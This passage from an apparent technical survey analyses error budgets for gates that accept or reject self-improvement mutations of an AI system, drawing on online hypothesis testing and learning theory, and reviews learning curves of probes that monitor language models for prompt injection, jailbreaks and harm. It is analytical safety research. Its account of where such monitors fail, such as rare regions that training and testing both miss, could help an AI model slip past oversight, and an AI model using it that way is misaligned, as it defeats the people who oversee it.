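On a real computer, every feature takes finitely many values. If some value occurs only among safe mutations, the gate can accept that value at no risk. Otherwise, L has a largest value and the bounded case applies, but that largest value may be so high that the bound is uninformative for a run of realistic length.

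### The bounded case for fresh evidence

Wu and colleagues prove a version of the bounded case in an appendix to the 2026 revision of their paper. Their gate tests each change on new trials, at error levels that add up to at most B. For each attempt, they compare the actual distribution of the new evidence with a reference distribution under which the probability of acceptance is at most that attempt's error level. The reference can be, for example, the distribution that a change with no effect would produce. If the ratio of the actual distribution to the reference never exceeds a constant C, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most C · B, so with probability 1 the system eventually stops accepting changes.

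The proof allows each proposal to depend on everything that happened before it. It also counts all acceptances, good or bad.

In the paper's example, each attempt uses at most N observations, each +1 or −1, and C is 2^N. With five observations per attempt, C is 32, so a budget of 0.05 allows at most 1.6 expected acceptances in total. With the 512 observations that Wu and colleagues use in their simulations, C is about 10¹⁵⁴. They point out that such a number can't be used to predict when acceptances will stop. Even if no change raises the average observation above 0.1, C is 1.1⁵¹², or about 10²¹.

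They also stress that the result doesn't mean every safe system must stagnate, because a system can collect more evidence per attempt as the run goes on. A learned gate can similarly avoid stagnation if its features become more informative. For example, if the largest likelihood ratio at step t were t, a gate with δₜ = c/t² could reach a true positive rate of c/t, and the sum of those rates is infinite.

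### A slow schedule that works for bell curves

For bell curves of equal width, L is unbounded, so some summable schedule meets both conditions. One such schedule is δₜ = c/(t ln² t), which doesn't require an elaborate block construction.

Put the unsafe mean at 0 and the safe mean at Δ, and let zₜ be the threshold that a fraction δₜ of unsafe mutations exceeds. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is exp(Δzₜ − Δ²/2), and every accepted reading has at least that ratio. Hence

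TPRₜ ≥ δₜ · exp(Δzₜ − Δ²/2)

As t grows, zₜ grows like √(2 ln t), so the exponential factor eventually outgrows any power of ln t, including the ln² t in the schedule's denominator. From some step onwards, TPRₜ is therefore above 1/t, and the sum diverges for any Δ above zero. If the schedule is c/t^p with p above 1, the sum converges, because the exponential factor grows more slowly than any power of t and can't offset the faster decay.

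The sum of the true positive rates diverges extremely slowly. With Δ = 1 and a total risk of 0.05, it reaches about 1.0 over the first million steps and passes 10 only around step 10²⁶. Under the schedule 0.05/(t(t+1)), the sum converges to about 0.6 over an endless run, so the two sums differ by less than half a safe mutation over the first million steps. With Δ = 0.09, close to the largest separation in Scrivens's simulated robots, t · TPRₜ keeps falling until t is above 10⁴⁰⁰.

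### How far the published claims reach

Scrivens acknowledges that Theorem 1 does not cover the schedule 1/(t ln² t), where the best classifier "may satisfy both dual conditions". For equal bell curves, it does. Scrivens attributes the missing coverage to the proof technique, which is based on Hölder's inequality, but no other technique could extend the theorem to such schedules because its conclusion is false for them. Elsewhere in the paper, Scrivens omits the restriction and writes of the utility condition that "even this weak condition cannot be met with bounded risk".

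The companion paper overstates its theorem. Its abstract limits the theorem to power-law schedules, but in the introduction Scrivens writes that, under overlap, "no classifier can satisfy both conditions simultaneously". The paper also draws too strong a conclusion from an experiment on artificial data, in which safe and unsafe points come from 50-dimensional bell curves with Δ between 0.5 and 2. Every classifier tested fails the dual conditions, including the likelihood-ratio test, which is optimal by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. At Δ = 2, the best one accepts 18.5% of unsafe points and 86.4% of safe ones. But these gates keep the same threshold at every step, and a constant nonzero false acceptance rate has an infinite sum. If the likelihood-ratio test raised its threshold so that its false acceptance rate followed c/(t ln² t), it would meet both conditions on the same data.

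Scrivens also extends the theorem to distributions that change during the run, assuming that the divergence of some order α stays below a common limit. For a schedule of c/t^p, the paper requires p > α. The correct requirement is p > α/(α − 1), which is equivalent to the condition pβ > 1 from the proof of Theorem 1. The two requirements agree only at α = 2. The error matters for the bell curves with a variance ratio of 3. Their divergence of order 1.4 is finite, so the published condition would cover a schedule of c/t², yet their true positive rates have an infinite sum under that schedule. The corrected condition requires p > 3.5, so it excludes this schedule.

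### Earlier work on online testing

Scrivens expresses safe self-improvement as two conditions on infinite sums. Statisticians had already studied nearly the same pair of conditions for years, in work on testing a stream of hypotheses one at a time, although Scrivens says the formulation has no precedent in hypothesis testing or AI safety. In statistical terms, the hypothesis being tested is "this mutation is unsafe", and rejecting it, which statisticians call a discovery, means accepting the mutation. The p-value is the fraction of unsafe mutations that look at least as safe as this one. The gate accepts the mutation when the p-value is at or below the error level for that step.

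Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, consider levels proportional to 1/(t lnᵃ(t+1)) with a above 1, which have a finite sum. They show that, for bell curves with any positive separation, the probability of a discovery at step t eventually exceeds c/t for every constant c, so the sum of these probabilities is infinite. This is the slow-schedule counterexample, published eleven years before Scrivens's paper. They also give an example where TPR is at least λ · δ^κ for small δ, with λ above zero and κ below 1. Levels proportional to (ln t)/t^(1/κ) are then enough for the same result. That example covers bell curves with a variance ratio of 3, for any κ above 1/3.

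However, they did not use the calculation to limit the total number of errors. Their procedure, LORD, restarts its sequence of levels after each discovery. If the chance of a discovery k steps after a restart is above c/k, with c greater than 1, the expected wait for the next discovery is finite, so the number of discoveries grows in proportion to the length of the run. LORD controls the expected proportion of false discoveries, but their number can grow without limit. If that proportion is controlled at 5%, a gate using LORD might accept about 50 unsafe mutations among its first 1,000 acceptances.

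Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, treat LORD as one of a family of rules that track an error budget, which each test reduces and each discovery increases. They note that summable levels, such as α/2ᵗ, also control the chance of any false discovery but make late discoveries very unlikely. For a safety gate, these increases are worrying because accepting an unsafe mutation adds as much to the budget as accepting a safe one.

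The closest precedent is *Online control of the familywise error rate*, in which Tian and Ramdas require a summable schedule and study how many true discoveries it allows. They use the same formula as Scrivens for the true positive rate under bell curves. They show that power-law levels give a finite expected number of discoveries, and prove that this number rises as the power p falls towards 1. For long runs, they recommend levels with a logarithmic factor, and their simulations use 1/((t+1) ln²(t+1)) by default. Schedules of this kind are a standard choice in the field, but they are not among the power-law schedules that Scrivens describes as covering all practically relevant risk budgets.

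The two conditions may well be new as a definition of safe self-improvement, but the conflict between them was already known and has a precedent even for updates to a learned model. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with showing in 2021 that approvals of medical prediction models become harder as the error budget runs out.

The online-testing literature also offers ways to make an error budget cover more tests. *An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control* (2023) describes procedures that recover the error level assigned to any hypothesis they reject. This recycling is valid when the aim is to avoid even one false discovery, because after a wrong rejection the failure has already happened, and a correct rejection used up none of the risk. In simulations by Tian and Ramdas, recycling hardly helps when true discoveries are spread evenly through the sequence, because much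 of the recovered error level goes to true null hypotheses, which for a safety gate correspond to unsafe mutations. It helps more when true discoveries cluster at the start.

Another method in *Online control of the familywise error rate* draws on the budget only when a p-value is above some cut-off, such as 1/2. Safe mutations tend to have low p-values, so the gate uses the budget mostly on unsafe ones. If a fixed share π of proposals is unsafe, the proposals are independent, and the p-values of unsafe mutations are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the expected total of the levels is at most B/π. For the 2D robot, where π is 0.81, that is at most 23% more than B. If only one proposal in a thousand were unsafe, the expected total could be a thousand times B, but it would still be finite, so the dividing line would not move.

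This method also requires independence between tests, or at least between tests that are far apart. That requirement is hard to defend in a self-improving run, because earlier acceptances shape the system that produces each new proposal.

### The ceiling for a finite run

No actual run is endless. Theorem 5 in Scrivens gives the most that any gate can achieve in N steps with a total risk of B:

U* = N · TPR*(B/N)

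Here TPR*(δ) is the highest true positive rate available at a false acceptance rate of δ. The proof starts from the fact that no gate's true positive rate can exceed TPR*(δₜ) at step t. The trade-off curve bends downwards, so an average of points on it never lies above the curve. The designer therefore does best by giving every step the same false acceptance rate, B/N. For equal bell curves, TPR*(δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x.

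The table gives the ceiling for B = 1. The column for Δ = 1 comes from Scrivens, and the others follow from the same formula with a different trade-off curve.

| Steps | Three-valued feature | Bell curves, Δ = 0.09 | Bell curves, Δ = 1 | Bell curves, same mean, variance ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1.27 | 9.24 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1.35 | 18.3 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 1.42 | 32.7 | 247 |
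| 100,000 | 6 | 1.49 | 54.8 | 1,080 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1.56 | 87.2 | 4,740 |

These are sums of true positive rates, so they equal the expected number of acceptances only if every proposal is safe. If 19% of proposals are safe, the expected number is 19% of the sum.

The table shows that as δ falls, the ratio TPR*(δ)/δ rises towards the largest value of L. If L is bounded, the ceiling therefore levels off at M · B, which is 6 for the three-valued feature. The ceiling keeps growing if L is unbounded, at a speed that depends on how often very high values of L occur.

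The formula for the ceiling, which Scrivens calls universal, holds for every way of dividing the budget. But the growth Scrivens describes, slower than any power of N, is specific to the equal bell curves in the proof. When the safe group has three times the variance of the unsafe group, high likelihood ratios are much more common, and the ceiling grows roughly as N^(2/3). Increasing N from ten thousand steps to a million then multiplies the ceiling by 19, compared with 2.7 for equal bell curves with Δ = 1.

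Scrivens also recommends Theorem 5 for runs in which the distributions change, but the proof uses one trade-off curve for all steps. The proof covers a changing run only if that curve lies on or above every step's curve. With equal bell curves, for example, this means using the largest Δ in the run.

Two sets of published figures also need care. The growth formula in the theory paper contains an extra division by √(4π ln(N/B)). For Δ = 1 at a million steps, the formula gives a ceiling of about 9 with this division and about 116 without it, which is much closer to the exact value of 87.2. In the companion paper, Scrivens lists ceilings of 1.2, 3.9 and 12.4 for a budget of 0.01 at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. These rise with the square root of N, so they must come from the looser bound based on Hölder's inequality. The exact ceilings for Δ = 1 are 0.33, 0.55 and 0.87.

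A budget of B = 1 is also very loose. If every proposal were unsafe and the gate's errors were independent, a gate that spread this budget over a long run would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe mutation. With B = 0.05 and Δ = 1, the ceiling is 3.2 at ten thousand steps and 7.6 at a million. The million-step ceiling is still more than seven times what the schedule 0.0237/(t ln² t) achieves over the same number of steps, so knowing the length of the run in advance helps a lot. With Δ = 0.09, the ceiling at a million steps is only 0.08, and the gate would most likely never accept a safe mutation.

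The limit is much less restrictive for short runs with informative features. For 500 steps, B = 1 and Δ = 2, the companion paper gives a ceiling of 95, so a gate could accept up to 19% of safe mutations. Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be adequate for runs of up to about 100 steps with a generous budget.

A designer can also use the formula to work out how good the features have to be. For the gate to accept half of all safe mutations, Δ must equal the threshold that a fraction B/N of unsafe mutations exceeds. With B = 0.05, the required separation is 3.9 standard deviations for a run of 1,000 steps and 5.3 for a million. The requirement rises slowly with the length of the run, but even the lower figure is more than 40 times the separations that Scrivens measured. Both figures are for a gate that uses the exact likelihood ratio, whereas a trained gate has to estimate the ratio from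 m labelled examples.

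## Choosing the rate at which error falls with sample size

The excess error of a trained gate, meaning its error beyond that of the best classifier, can fall like 1/√m, like 1/m or exponentially in the number of labels m. The rate depends on what the designer can assume about the proposals and the family of classifiers. Cutting excess error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels at the 1/√m rate, ten times as many at the 1/m rate, and only a fixed number of extra labels at an exponential rate. Scrivens's Proposition 2, which requires on the order of t^(2p) labels by step t, corresponds to the 1/√m rate, the slowest of the three.

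### What a small excess error means for a gate

Learning theory distinguishes two cases. In the first, called the realizable case, some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors. The excess error is then the whole error R. The false acceptance rate δ is at most R / P(unsafe), so it falls to zero as R does.

In the agnostic case, every classifier in the family may make errors, and the trained gate approaches the best of them as data grows. Suppose safe and unsafe mutations are equally common and their readings follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The classifier with the fewest errors accepts every reading above the midpoint, including those of 31% of unsafe mutations. More data brings the trained gate's false acceptance rate closer to 31%, so even a gate with zero excess error would not meet a required rate of one in a million.

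The designer can change the target by weighting false acceptances more heavily, for example by counting each as ten errors. The best rule on the same bell curves then accepts 0.25% of unsafe mutations and 3.6% of safe ones. This weighted error falls at the same rates as before, with larger constants, but the gate still approaches a fixed point on the trade-off curve. To follow a falling risk schedule, the gate has to keep moving its threshold as well as learn.

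### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

If the labelled examples are drawn independently from the distribution that will produce the future proposals, a uniform guarantee gives one bound on the excess error that holds whatever that distribution is. A designer can therefore state the bound before collecting any data.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Gates that accept every reading above some cut have d = 1, because they can give a single reading either label but cannot accept the lower of two readings and reject the higher. Gates with a flat boundary in k features have d = k + 1, which is 14 for the robot's 13 features and 241 for its 240 raw parameters.

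The realizable case has a short proof when the family contains a finite number M of classifiers. A classifier with error above ε labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any such classifier fits all the examples is therefore at most M · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small failure probability φ gives

ε = (ln M + ln(1/φ)) / m

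With a million classifiers, 1,000 examples and φ = 0.05, every classifier that fits the data has an error of at most 1.7%, with 95% confidence. Requiring higher confidence raises this bound only slightly, because the bound depends on φ only through its logarithm.

For infinite families, d · ln(m/d) replaces ln M, up to a constant. The factor ln(m/d) is unavoidable in general when the learner chooses an arbitrary classifier that fits the data, but other learners avoid it. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove this for a very simple learner that splits the examples into three equal blocks, trains a classifier without training errors on each block, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only on inputs where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and these are rare enough that the error is of order (d + ln(1/φ))/m.

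Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound has the better rate, but its constant is 10⁷, so with d = 14 and 95% confidence it stays above 1 until m passes 170 million. An older bound that they use in the proof has the extra logarithm but much smaller constants, so it gives better numbers for now. It guarantees an error of at most 1% for any classifier with d = 14 that fits 82,000 examples. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes about 1.1 million examples, and guaranteeing 1% for a flat boundary in the robot's 240 raw parameters takes 1.4 million. These figures assume that a flat boundary can separate safe mutations from unsafe ones perfectly, which nobody has shown for the robot.

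In the agnostic case the guarantee weakens to order √(d/m), because the learner has to compare classifiers that all make errors. If one classifier errs on 25% of proposals and another on 26%, their expected error counts on 1,000 examples differ by 10, while each count fluctuates by about 14. The learner needs perhaps 100,000 examples to choose reliably between them. Error rates of 1% and 2% are much easier to tell apart, because the expected counts again differ by 10 but the actual counts fluctuate by only 3 or 4.

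The rate should therefore improve when the best classifier in the family has a small error τ. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, study the combined form

excess error ≈ √(τd/m) + d/m

which leaves out constants and the confidence term. The two parts are equal at m = d/τ. With d = 14 and τ = 1%, the excess error falls like 1/m for roughly the first 1,400 examples and like 1/√m after that. Ignoring constants, an excess error of 0.1% takes about 150,000 examples when τ is 1% and 3.5 million when τ is 25%.

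Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors does not quite achieve this. Hanneke and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to classifiers in the family can lose a factor of √ln(1/τ), so it may need up to 4.6 times as many labels at τ = 1%. Their algorithm avoids the loss by looking for two near-best classifiers that often disagree. When two classifiers disagree, exactly one is wrong, so the proposals they disagree on contain a large share of their errors, and both do better on the rest. The algorithm trains a separate classifier for those proposals and repeats the search on the rest.

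That algorithm still had a factor of ln⁵(m/d) on the d/m part, which is about 2,000 when m is 100 times d. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removed this factor, so theory now gives the best possible uniform rate for every τ, up to a constant. The paper's constant is 7 × 10⁸, so a designer can use the formula to see how the number of labels scales with d, τ and ε, but not to calculate the number itself.

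### When few proposals are hard to call

The square-root rate allows for distributions in which many mutations are almost equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If such mutations are rare, the error falls faster. Let e(x) again be the probability that a mutation with features x is safe. A wrong decision at x raises the probability of error there by |2e(x) − 1| compared with the best possible rule. When e(x) is near 1/2, a wrong decision is therefore hard to detect but adds little error.

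Massart's noise condition excludes these cases by requiring |2e(x) − 1| ≥ h for some fixed h > 0 and every x. This keeps e(x) away from 1/2, which is almost the reverse of strict overlap, where e(x) stays away from 0 and 1. For a gate that takes all the simulated robot's parameters as input, the deterministic oracle makes e(x) either 0 or 1, so the condition holds with h = 1.

To see what the condition gives, suppose the trained gate disagrees with the best rule on a share r of proposals and has excess error ε. Each disagreement costs at least h, so r ≤ ε/h. Over m examples, the expected difference between their error counts is εm. The difference fluctuates by about √(rm), since only disagreements contribute to it. Training can confuse the gate with the best rule only if the fluctuation is at least as large as the expected difference:

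εm ≤ √(rm) ≤ √(εm/h), which gives ε ≤ 1/(hm)

For a family of VC dimension d that contains the best rule, the rate is d/(hm), up to a logarithmic factor. This is smaller than √(d/m) once m exceeds d/h², which is 1,400 examples for d = 14 and h = 0.1.

Alexandre Tsybakov's condition is milder. It allows values of e(x) near 1/2 but limits how common they are. For some exponent a ≥ 0 and constant C, the share of proposals with |2e(x) − 1| between 0 and s must be at most C · s^a. The disagreements then fall into two groups. Those that cost less than s make up at most C · s^a of all proposals, and those that cost more make up at most ε/s. Choosing s to balance the two makes r at most of order ε^(a/(1+a)). Putting this into the inequality εm ≤ √(rm) gives

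ε of order m^(−(1+a)/(2+a))

The exponent is 1/2 at a = 0, 2/3 at a = 1 and 3/4 at a = 2, and it approaches 1 as a grows. This derivation also assumes the best rule is in the family.

Equal bell curves have a = 1, because e(x) passes through 1/2 at a steady slope. A gate that picks the cut with the fewest training errors therefore has an excess error of order m^(−2/3). A gate that estimates the two means and puts the cut halfway between them does better. It misplaces the cut by about 1/√m, and its excess error is proportional to the square of that distance because the error curve is flat at its lowest point. With Δ = 1 and equal numbers of safe and unsafe mutations, the excess error is about 0.09/m, which is less than one in 10,000 after 1,000 examples. The irreducible error is still 31%. If the features don't follow bell curves, the gate that uses the means may converge to the wrong cut.

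Jean-Yves Audibert and Tsybakov showed in 2007 that this advantage does not depend on bell curves. A plug-in rule estimates e(x) itself and accepts when the estimate is above 1/2. If e(x) has s continuous derivatives or so, and proposals are spread fairly evenly over k features, the excess error falls as

m^(−s(1+a)/(2s+k))

This rate can be faster than 1/m, but not when a smooth e(x) crosses 1/2 where there are many proposals, because a is then at most 1. The number of features matters more for a gate. With the robot's 13 features, s = 2 and a = 1, the exponent is only 0.24, so a tenfold reduction would take about 18,000 times as many labels.

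### Why no learner can do better on every distribution

Error can't fall faster than 1/m because all the training examples can miss a region. Suppose a region contains a share ε of all proposals, and the mutations in it are either all safe or all unsafe. All m examples miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. Without an example from the region, a learner can only guess, and in one of the two cases its guess is wrong and adds ε to its error. For a region with 1% of proposals, 100 examples all miss it 37% of the time, and it takes 299 to bring that chance below 5%.

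The VC dimension matters when there are many such regions. Suppose the family can label d points in every possible way, and the distribution puts most of its probability on one point and divides the remaining 6ε equally among the other d − 1. After m = (d − 1)/(6ε) examples, each rare point has about a 37% chance of being unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner mislabels half of the unseen points, so its expected error is about 6ε · 0.37 · 0.5, or 1.1ε. No learner can therefore guarantee an expected error below ε with fewer than about (d − 1)/(6ε) labels. For d = 14 and ε = 1%, that is 217 labels, compared with the 82,000 that are sufficient under the older upper bound. The number needed for a worst-case distribution lies between the two.

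The square root arises because two slightly biased coins are hard to tell apart. Suppose many mutations share one reading, and the probability that such a mutation is safe is either 1/2 + b or 1/2 − b. Making the wrong decision for that reading raises the probability of error by 2b. Among m labels, the expected number of safe ones is bm above or below m/2, with a standard deviation of about √m/2. With b = 0.01, a majority vote over 100 labels is wrong about 42% of the time, and one over 10,000 labels about 2% of the time.

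Pinsker's inequality extends this to every possible learner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins is about 8b² per toss, so the total variation distance between the two sets of m labels is at most 2b√m. With m = 1/(16b²), this distance is at most 1/2, and any learner picks the wrong coin at least a quarter of the time, on average over the two cases. Its expected excess error is then at least b/2. Writing ε for b/2 gives

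m ≥ 1/(64ε²)

as the least number of labels that could guarantee an excess error below ε. This is about 156 labels for ε = 1% and 15,600 for ε = 0.1%.

The coin example also explains the other rates. If only a share p of proposals has the uncertain reading, the best classifier's error τ is about p/2. The learner gets about pm relevant labels and cannot detect a bias b much below 1/√(pm). At that bias, guessing the wrong way adds 2bp to the error, which is of order √(τ/m). Under Massart's condition the bias must be at least h/2, but the uncertain reading can be rare. If its share is about 1/(h²m), the learner gets about 1/h² relevant labels, too few to detect a bias of h/2, and the excess error is of order 1/(hm).

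To bring d into the square-root bound, place one coin on each of d points and give every point an equal share of the proposals. For d of at least 8, one can choose M ≥ 2^(d/8) combinations of biases such that any two differ in at least d/8 of the coins. Fano's inequality says how often a learner must misidentify the true combination:

P(wrong combination) ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M

Here I is the information that the m labels carry about the combination, which is at most about 8b²m. Since ln M is at least 0.087d, the labels are not enough to identify the combination reliably unless m is at least of order d/b². A gate that was wrong on fewer than a sixteenth of the points would be enough to identify it, so with too few labels the gate risks an excess error of at least b/8. With b proportional to ε, m must therefore be of order d/ε².

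Mathiasen and colleagues combine these lower bounds into a single bound of order √(τd/m) + d/m, which they trace to work by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. The bound holds even for randomized learners and for learners that may choose a classifier outside the family.

### Rates for one fixed distribution

In these constructions the difficult region shrinks as m grows. With 1,000 examples it contains about one proposal in 1,000, and with a million examples about one in a million. A real source of proposals does not change with the size of the training set. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) therefore fixes the distribution first and then lets m grow. A family has universal rate R(m) if some learner's expected error stays below C · R(cm) for every realizable distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution.

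The three-valued feature shows how much this changes, even in the agnostic case. If half of all proposals are unsafe, a gate can follow the majority label at each reading. Six in seven high readings are safe, so the gate picks the wrong label for high readings only if at least half of the high examples in its training data happen to be unsafe. A standard tail bound limits the expected excess error, over high and low readings together, to 0.5 · 0.895^m after m labels. With 100 labels this is below one in 100,000, while the irreducible error remains 25%.

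Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial families, only three optimal universal rates exist: exponential, 1/m and arbitrarily slow. "Arbitrarily slow" means that for any rate, however slow, some distribution makes the error fall more slowly. Two kinds of tree determine which rate a family has.

A Littlestone tree is a tree of test cases in which each node holds one reading, its two branches stand for the labels safe and unsafe, and every path agrees with some classifier in the family. For gates that accept any real number above a cut between 0 and 1, the tree can start with the reading 0.5. If 0.5 is safe, the cut lies below it and the next reading is 0.25; if it is unsafe, the next reading is 0.75. This halving never ends, so the tree is infinite, and the best universal rate is 1/m.

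Now let the feature be a whole number, so that the gate accepts readings of t or more for some positive whole number t. If the first reading in the tree is 100 and its label is safe, only 100 values of t remain possible, so that branch must end. A larger first reading allows a deeper tree, but no tree has infinite depth, so the family has an exponential rate.

In a Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone (VCL) tree, the first node holds one reading, each node on the second level holds two, each node on the third holds three, and so on. Every labelling of the readings at a node must be possible. A family with finite VC dimension d cannot label d + 1 readings in every way, so its tree has at most d levels and its rate is at least as fast as 1/m. A family that contains every possible rule on the whole numbers can label any number of new readings freely, so its tree is infinite and its rate is arbitrarily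 slow.

A family of classifiers can have infinite VC dimension and still be learned quickly. Bousquet and colleagues describe separate blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points, where a classifier may accept any set of points within a single block. The VC dimension is infinite because the blocks have no largest size. But one safe point identifies the block and leaves only finitely many classifiers, so the error falls exponentially even though the family has no uniform guarantee.

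The rate also depends on the choice of learner. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) studies learners that output any classifier consistent with the data, and finds four possible rates: exponential, 1/m, (ln m)/m and arbitrarily slow. On the whole-number feature, such a learner guarantees only 1/m. Suppose every proposal is unsafe. A gate that fits the data may place its cut just above the highest reading so far. It will then wrongly accept the next proposal if its reading sets a new record, which has a probability of up to 1/(m + 1). A gate that rejects everything until it has seen a safe example would make no errors here. If some proposals are safe, the chance of having seen none of them falls exponentially, and the first one seen leaves finitely many possible cuts, so the more cautious gate's error still falls exponentially, which is faster than 1/m.

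*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to families without a perfect classifier. Finite families still have an exponential rate. Infinite families without an infinite Littlestone tree have rates arbitrarily close to exponential, such as e^(−m/ln m), but slightly slower. Families with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have an excess error that falls faster than 1/√m, though possibly only slightly faster. The remaining families have arbitrarily slow rates.

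Flat boundaries in two or more features, and cuts on a continuous feature, belong to the group whose error falls only slightly faster than 1/√m. This may be because, under Tsybakov's condition, each distribution with a > 0 has an exponent above 1/2, but that exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, so no single exponent above 1/2 holds for all of them.

### Why nobody can certify the fast rate in advance

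Every family of classifiers on a computer is finite, so every gate formally has an exponential rate. For a finite family in the realizable case, Bousquet and colleagues bound the expected error by the number of classifiers times (1 − ε₀)^m, where ε₀ is the smallest nonzero error of any classifier in the family. A cut stored as a 32-bit number has about four billion possible positions, and ε₀ might be one in a billion, so the exponential decay would begin only after tens of billions of labels.

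The designer does not know ε₀, h and a in the noise conditions, or C and c in the universal rates, because they all depend on the distribution of proposals. Any error that the designer promises for a given m, before knowing the distribution, must hold for every distribution that remains possible. This makes the promise a uniform guarantee, so the lower bounds for uniform guarantees apply. With d = 14 and 100,000 labels, the designer cannot promise an expected error below about 2 in 100,000, even in the realizable case.

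A good learning curve does not rule out errors in a rare region, because test examples can miss that region just as training examples can. If a gate errs on only one proposal in 100,000, a test on 100,000 fresh examples finds no error 37% of the time. Extra knowledge can help, such as a proof that behaviour changes smoothly with the parameters, but the designer cannot get that knowledge from the shape of the curve.

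### Learning curves of safety classifiers

The closest measurements come from classifiers that monitor language models, because the robot experiments do not vary the number of labels systematically. One of Scrivens's networks fitted all 1,000 of its training labels, but its false acceptance rates still added up to 52.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) train probes on 32 to a million labels, across 20 models and six tasks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The training texts come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't rely on superficial cues. Wu and Wei measure the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful text and a random harmless text in the wrong order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

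In their fitted curves, this ranking error starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor that depends on the monitored model's size. With many labels, the distance to the floor shrinks like m^(−g). The table gives the steepness g for probes that read all layers of the Qwen2.5 models, and the number of labels the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model needed to reach each of four ranking errors.

| Task | Steepness g | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
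|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.37 | 250 | 1,600 | 8,200 | not reached |
| General harm | 0.42 | 96 | 330 | 920 | 19,000 |
| Policy violation | 0.73 | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 | not reached |
| Truth of statements | 0.91 | 6,200 | 16,000 | not reached | not reached |
| Jailbreaks | 0.94 | 5,000 | 61,000 | not reached | not reached |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 870 | 1,400 | 3,000 | not reached |

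A task with a steeper curve is not necessarily easier. Probes for general harm have one of the lowest values of g but need the fewest labels at every level, because they start to improve after a few dozen examples and have a low floor. The value of g also depends on the type of probe. On the truth task, a simpler probe that reads a single layer at the last word has g = 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the probe that reads all layers, although the simpler probe approaches its floor with fewer labels.

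The fitted exponent g depends on the choice of floor. Wu and Wei take the floor from the errors measured at a million labels, so the fit cannot show any improvement beyond that point. For most tasks they prefer to fix g at 1, which makes the fit only slightly less accurate, but for general harm and prompt injection it makes the fit much worse. Ranking error also differs from misclassification error, and we can infer little from it about the very low false acceptance rates that a long run requires.

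Values of g below 1/2 are consistent with the √(d/m) guarantee, which is only an upper limit. A curve can fall slowly for a long time while staying below it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a simple model in which the slope depends on how often different situations occur. If K situations are equally common, the share a learner has not yet seen falls like e^(−m/K). If the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+z), the learner has mostly seen those with a frequency above 1/m, and the unseen share falls like m^(−z/(1+z)). With z = 0.6, the exponent is 0.375. Rare kinds of harmful request could produce slopes like the measured ones, though Wu and Wei do not test this explanation.

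Two other papers give less detailed curves. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports the F1 score of a fine-tuned guard model, which combines the share of harmful texts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score rises from 0.746 with 500 training examples to 0.840 with 5,000, so the shortfall from a perfect score falls roughly like m^(−0.2). That shortfall includes any error that more data would not remove, and the excess above this floor may well fall faster. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) finds no clear plateau up to a million labelled chunks of text. Its probe catches 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, so as a gate it would have a false acceptance rate of about 7%.

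The useful quantity for planning is the factor by which m must grow to cut the excess error tenfold. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and c is an unknown constant that depends on the distribution.

| Assumption | Excess error falls like | Growth in m for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution, some classifier in the family is perfect | d/m | 10 |
| Any distribution, no classifier need be perfect | √(d/m) | 100 |
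| Any distribution, best classifier has error τ | √(τd/m) + d/m | about 10 while m is below d/τ, then up to 100 |
| Massart's condition with gap h, best rule in the family | d/(hm) | 10 |
| Tsybakov's condition with exponent a, best rule in the family | (d/m)^((1+a)/(2+a)) | 32 at a = 1, between 10 and 100 in general |
| Plug-in rule, k features, smoothness s, Tsybakov exponent a | m^(−s(1+a)/(2s+k)) | 18,000 at k = 13, s = 2, a = 1 |
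| Fixed distribution, perfect classifier, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−cm) | none; about 2.3/c extra labels |
| Fixed distribution, perfect classifier, infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | 1/(cm) | 10 |
| Fixed distribution, no perfect classifier, finite family | e^(−cm) | none; about 2.3/c extra labels |
| Fixed distribution, no perfect classifier, infinite family without an infinite Littlestone tree | almost e^(−cm) | close to 1 once m is large |
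| Fixed distribution, no perfect classifier, infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | slightly faster than 1/√m | up to about 100 |
| Fixed distribution, infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slowly | no limit |
| Measured ranking error above its floor, Wu and Wei | m^(−0.37) to m^(−1.33) | 500 to 6 |

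## Setting the acceptance rule from few unsafe examples

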